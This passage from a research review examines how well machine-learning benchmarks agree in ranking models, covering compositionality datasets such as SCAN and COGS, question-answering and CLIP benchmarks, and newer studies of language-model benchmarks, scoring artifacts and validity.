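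Sun and colleagues found a similar effect with their six models. On the Jump split, BART scored 0.4% on SCAN and 67.6% on NACS. NACS generally agreed less with SCAN than with the other datasets, even though NACS and SCAN contain the same commands and actions. The length splits of NACS and SCAN were an exception, with a concurrence of 0.73. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because many models fail both. The Transformer and Neural-BTG, for instance, scored 0.0% on each.

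### Spaces and brackets

Exact match, the usual score for these datasets, counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the reference. Sun and colleagues found this too strict, because T5 often put spaces in slightly different places from the reference and had no "<" symbol in its vocabulary. They corrected for such differences before scoring.

Ignoring harmless spaces in the scoring raised T5's score on the COGS generalization set from 0 to 82.9%. The model's answers were the same, but it would have ranked last instead of first if those spaces had counted as errors. On GeoQuery's random split, the correction raised T5's score by 77 points and didn't change the scores of BART or Neural-BTG.

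Spider's designers provide their own version of exact match, meant to be more lenient. The Transformer's score on the random split falls from 42.5% to 0 under this version, because the official program rejects many of the model's outputs as invalid queries. Both LSTMs also fall to 0, and BART moves from last place to third. BART's last place on this split was a major reason Spider's splits disagreed with one another, so the disagreement depends partly on the scoring rule.

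The notation used for the correct answers can matter as much as the scoring. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, changed details of COGS's notation that don't affect meaning. In COGS, a model has to write `x _ 3` for the word in position 3, although the number alone would be enough. Wu and colleagues removed the `x _` and trained a Transformer and an LSTM 20 times each. Some test sentences use a name as an object when the training data showed that name only by itself. On these sentences, the Transformer improved from 62% to 81%. The LSTM did not improve (22% before and 18% after), so the gap between the two models widened.

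The position numbers also cause difficulty because COGS's tests of deeper nesting use longer sentences than the training data. If the highest position in training is 47, the model has never had to write 48. Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences together, which made the examples longer without nesting them more deeply. Both models then did far better on deeper nesting than any published system had, so their earlier failure was largely due to length.

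In the hardest part of COGS, models see phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects in training, then have to interpret them as subjects in testing. Both models scored 0. Wu and colleagues question whether this test is fair, because a learner could reasonably conclude from the training data that such phrases occur only as objects. The numbering also makes the test harder, because objects come late in a sentence, so models learn to link these phrases to high numbers.

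Wu and colleagues tried several additions to the training data to break this link. When they moved some objects to the front of the sentence and inserted "um" at random, the Transformer reached 20.5% and the LSTM 8.7%. When they added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", the Transformer reached 24.7% and the LSTM 54.9%, reversing the models' ranking on the same test. However, both additions change more than notation, because they also give the models new kinds of sentence to learn from.

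ReCOGS, the revised benchmark, combines several of these changes and replaces the position numbers with random ones. Its scoring rule accepts any consistent renumbering, so `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` counts as the same as `table(1) AND sturdy(1)`. On the test that both models had failed completely, the LSTM scored 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. ReCOGS is harder than COGS overall, partly because models can no longer use word positions to find the right numbers.

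### Word combinations in image benchmarks

A related problem affects tests of CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions. In some of these tests, a model must choose between a correct caption and one in which two objects have swapped attributes, such as colour. Peng, Uselis and colleagues examined whether the models might already have seen the correct combinations in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026). They used COCO, a collection of captioned images, as a stand-in for the training data. In one benchmark, 79.8% of the combinations in the correct captions also occurred in COCO, compared with 41.8% of those in the swapped captions. A model could therefore do well by choosing the caption with the more familiar combinations.

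Peng and colleagues then kept only the examples in which either all or none of the combinations occur in COCO, so that familiarity no longer favours the correct caption. The ranking of the models changed. They also built an artificial dataset in which they controlled which combinations were new. All nine CLIP models became less accurate as more of the combinations were new. Two other benchmarks showed broadly the same decline, with more noise.

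CLIP can still handle some new combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reports tests on objects that never appeared together in the pretraining data. How often each object had appeared separately predicted CLIP's accuracy, which suggests that CLIP can recombine objects it knows. The two findings are compatible, because recognizing that an image contains a cube and a ball is easier than telling which of them is red.

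## What studies of other benchmarks show about disagreement

When Liu and colleagues introduced concurrence, they applied it to question-answering benchmarks and found far more agreement than Sun and colleagues later found among compositionality benchmarks. Studies of more recent language models have mostly found a level of agreement somewhere between the two.

### Question-answering benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared 32 benchmarks using 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020, half of them pretrained. In each benchmark, the model reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question or fill a blank. People wrote the questions for six of the benchmarks. The tau values for the 15 pairs of these six range from 0.69 to 0.94 and average 0.84, compared with an average of 0.54 for the natural splits in the compositionality study.

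The six benchmarks differ in what they are meant to test. SQuAD has fairly direct questions about Wikipedia passages, HotpotQA requires models to combine several facts, and DROP requires arithmetic. Yet SQuAD agrees closely with HotpotQA (0.92) and fairly well with DROP (0.77). Liu and colleagues suggest that almost all these questions require a model to work out who did what to whom, or that getting better at this also helps with the specialised questions.

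The 20 approaches are also easier to rank than Sun and colleagues' six. On five of the six benchmarks, every pretrained approach scores higher than every approach without pretraining. This gap fixes the order of 100 of the 190 pairs of approaches, so two benchmarks that share it would have an average tau of about 0.53 even if their orderings of the other pairs were unrelated. In the compositionality study, pretraining helped much less on SCAN than on GeoQuery or COGS. But the gap doesn't account for all the agreement. SQuAD and NewsQA have a tau of 0.87 overall, and tau calculated from the published scores is 0.78 among the pretrained approaches and 0.69 among the others.

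The question-answering benchmarks also resemble one another more than the compositionality datasets do. They all require the same kind of output, and each draws its training and test examples from the same distribution. Matching training and test distributions can't be enough by itself to make benchmarks agree, since SCAN's random split had negative concurrence with GeoQuery's.

Artificial text did not always lower agreement. Liu and colleagues built one benchmark from database facts, with "sentences" such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". To answer its questions, a model often has to recognise a different name for the same person or place. This benchmark had high concurrence with SQuAD.

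Another artificial benchmark, bAbI, had low concurrence with the human-written ones. It consists of short generated stories about people who move around and carry things, with questions such as "Where is Mary?" Models tended to score either almost perfectly or close to chance, so their scores gave little basis for ranking them.

### A more compositional version of bAbI

Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Dyna-bAbI*, made new bAbI tests that combine skills the original tasks cover separately. For example, one original task requires a model to track objects and another requires it to work out whom "he" refers to, while a new question can require both. The models trained only on the original tasks.

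The original tasks had tau values with SQuAD between −0.35 and 0.03. A new test that mixed two tasks reached 0.51, and one that mixed seven reached 0.78. Tamari and colleagues conclude that making a test more compositional raises its concurrence with natural data.

Difficulty could explain the same result. On the seven original tasks, the five models in the paper's main results table all scored between 96.8% and 99.98%. On the mixed test they scored between 22% and 63%, so their scores could differ more. A version of bAbI that was harder for some other reason might also have agreed better with SQuAD.

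SQuAD doesn't withhold combinations from training, either. If the new test ranks models much as SQuAD does, it may largely measure how well they answer questions in general. The close agreement between GeoQuery's random split and Spider's template split raised the same doubt.

### How the choice of models changes the result

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (also titled *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*), Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) examined how much such results depend on researchers' choices. They used scores from over 200 models on more than 50 benchmarks. For two popular tests of chatbots, LMSys Arena and MT-Bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included. With the smallest sets of models, the standard deviation of tau approached 0.25. They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random. Sun and colleagues used six.

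Agreement also falls when models are close in quality. Two benchmarks can agree well across a wide range of models and still disagree about the best few, which are often the ones users choose between.

Measured agreement also depends on the type of correlation. Pearson's correlation was about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau for the same benchmarks. On the line fitted to the two measures, Sun and colleagues' threshold of 0.7 for tau corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.81.

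Perlitz and colleagues propose replacing fixed thresholds with a relative one. They count a benchmark as agreeing with a reference if its correlation with that reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. This helps identify outliers, but most benchmarks would pass even if they all agreed poorly, so it can't show whether compositionality benchmarks agree well enough to be interchangeable.

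### Current language models

Sun, Liu and Tamari's teams all trained each model on the benchmark before testing it. People now usually just give a language model instructions.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares benchmark results for models released up to late 2025. It reports a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. These are Spearman correlations, which are ordinary correlations between ranks and are usually higher than tau. If scores followed a normal distribution, 0.73 would correspond to a tau of about 0.54.

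Some pairs of benchmarks in this comparison have only five models in common. Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, because almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks themselves instead of collecting published scores. The models received no examples or further training. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their creators say they measure: 17 cover capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 cover safety concepts such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They then left out eight benchmarks, four because the best models scored barely higher than the median model and four because the scores depended heavily on the answer format.

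Capability benchmarks with the same label generally ranked models similarly. But except for summarization benchmarks, they often agreed just as well with benchmarks under a different capability label. For example, a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark could rank models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks. Safety benchmarks agreed much less. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks with the same label were close to zero or negative.

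Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which questions a model would get right, first from one ability score per model and then from a separate score for each benchmark. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate scores improved AUC by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label, by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label.

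The 56 benchmarks don't include SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery or Spider, so these results can't show whether the compositionality finding holds for prompted models. Repeating the 2023 study with such models would also be difficult, because the splits keep some combinations out of the training data, and researchers who only prompt a finished model can't control its pretraining data.

### Giving every model the same practice

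Models may rank differently on two benchmarks because their developers prepared them for different tasks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this by fine-tuning 61 models on the training data of each of 24 benchmarks before ranking them. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The question-answering benchmark NQ-Open had initially disagreed most with the others, and its average tau rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

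| Study | Models | Tests | Trained on each test's training data? | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, compositionality | 6 | 18 splits | Yes | 0.22 |
| Liu and colleagues, human-written questions | 20 | 6 benchmarks | Yes | 0.84 |
| Zhang and colleagues, before fine-tuning | 61 | 24 benchmarks | No | 0.52 |
| Zhang and colleagues, after fine-tuning | 61 | 24 benchmarks | Yes | 0.76 |

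Test-time RL alignment, a related method for benchmarks that have no training set, uses a single example and then reinforcement learning on the test questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that this also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, closer together.

Sun and colleagues also gave every model the same training data, but the models' rankings still differed between benchmarks. The choice of models is one likely reason. Zhang and colleagues' models are all pretrained Transformers, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). After fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in their scores, up from 70% before, and models pretrained with more computation tended to score higher on that factor. The six models in the compositionality study have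 different architectures, and only two are pretrained, so there is no reason to expect their scores to follow such a simple order.

Ordinary training data also gives a model practice with the kind of question it will face in the test, whereas a compositional split leaves the tested combinations out of fine-tuning. T5 may have learned some of those combinations in pretraining, so the same training data may not prepare the models equally.

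### What low agreement can mean

Some disagreement between benchmarks is noise from the choice of questions. *BenchBrowser* presents a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for questions relevant to a particular use, such as writing programs. The study ranked eight models on the questions the tool found and compared the result with the ranking from a benchmark made for that use. To estimate the noise, it also measured how well a small sample from the dedicated benchmark matched the whole. For some uses, the questions from elsewhere agreed with the dedicated benchmark about as well as such a sample did, but they agreed much less for others, where sample size couldn't explain the difference.

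Two tests can also disagree because they measure different abilities under the same name. A search for "solving puzzles" found questions about the positions of coloured objects and a request for help with a crossword. Both are reasonable tests, but there is little reason to expect the same model to be best at both.

Some refusal benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and others penalise it for refusing harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other. They take this as a sign that the two kinds measure distinct concepts, as the benchmarks' designers intended. But a strongly negative correlation, unlike one near zero, is evidence that two tests are related. Both kinds may largely measure how readily a model refuses, which raises its score on one and lowers it on the other.

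The format of a test can change how models rank even when the subject stays the same. In the *BenchBrowser* comparison, the best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on text-completion questions. The completion questions may also have tested something other than knowledge of the religion, since one example is about how to learn about ancient Hinduism.

Desai and colleagues found clearer evidence in tests of bias. The race and gender versions of one test agreed better with each other than two different tests of gender bias did. If the tests measured racial and gender bias as such, the two gender tests should have agreed better.

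They also report that a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they reduced format to whether a language model graded the answers, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero. This analysis covers only reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A language model graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning benchmarks, so the apparent effect of grading may be mostly a difference between refusal and the other two concepts.

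Scoring can also make a test partly invalid. In Desai and colleagues' version of bAbI, the instructions asked for a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a route of two steps, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions would be marked wrong, and 47 of the 53 models failed all 52. bAbI was one of the eight benchmarks that Desai and colleagues left out.

A test can be scored correctly and still measure the wrong thing. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes the question "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average correlations differed by 0.15 (95% confidence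 interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

Even in this case, low agreement with the other bias benchmarks would not have been enough to identify the problem, because those benchmarks also disagree with one another. The evidence for the problem is the benchmark's correlation with reasoning and the content of its questions.

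### Why high agreement can mislead

Liu and colleagues showed that two benchmarks can agree even when they have little in common. They built one from random words, in which each passage is a meaningless list of 150 words. The question is a scrambled copy of part of the list with one word missing, and the model has to find that word. Among approaches without pretraining, this benchmark had high concurrence with SQuAD. Liu and colleagues explain that both reward a model for matching words in the question to similar words in the passage. Someone who looked only at those approaches could have wrongly concluded that the random lists test reading comprehension.

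The difference appeared with pretrained models, because pretraining helped on SQuAD but not on the random lists. Overall agreement was low as a result. Whether two tests seem to measure the same thing can therefore depend on which models researchers compare.

Tests may also agree because they share source material. Five of Liu and colleagues' six human-written benchmarks use Wikipedia passages, but the sixth, NewsQA, uses news articles and agrees with the others about as well as they agree with each other.

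General ability is harder to rule out. If larger models do better at almost everything, tests of unrelated abilities will rank them alike. In Zhang and colleagues' study, language-understanding benchmarks had an average tau of 0.75 with one another after fine-tuning, and between 0.71 and 0.76 with benchmarks in other categories. Fine-tuning had made the rankings more consistent, but language-understanding benchmarks no longer clearly agreed more with one another than with benchmarks in, say, medicine.

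For this reason, psychologists also check that a test agrees less with tests of other abilities, a property they call discriminant validity. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with each of several methods and comparing all the correlations. Results for the same trait should agree across methods, and agree more than results for different traits do.

The comparison of GeoQuery and Spider comes close to this design, with the splitting strategies as traits and the datasets as methods. But results on the two datasets agreed no better when both were split with the same strategy, so there is no sign that the strategies measure separate abilities.
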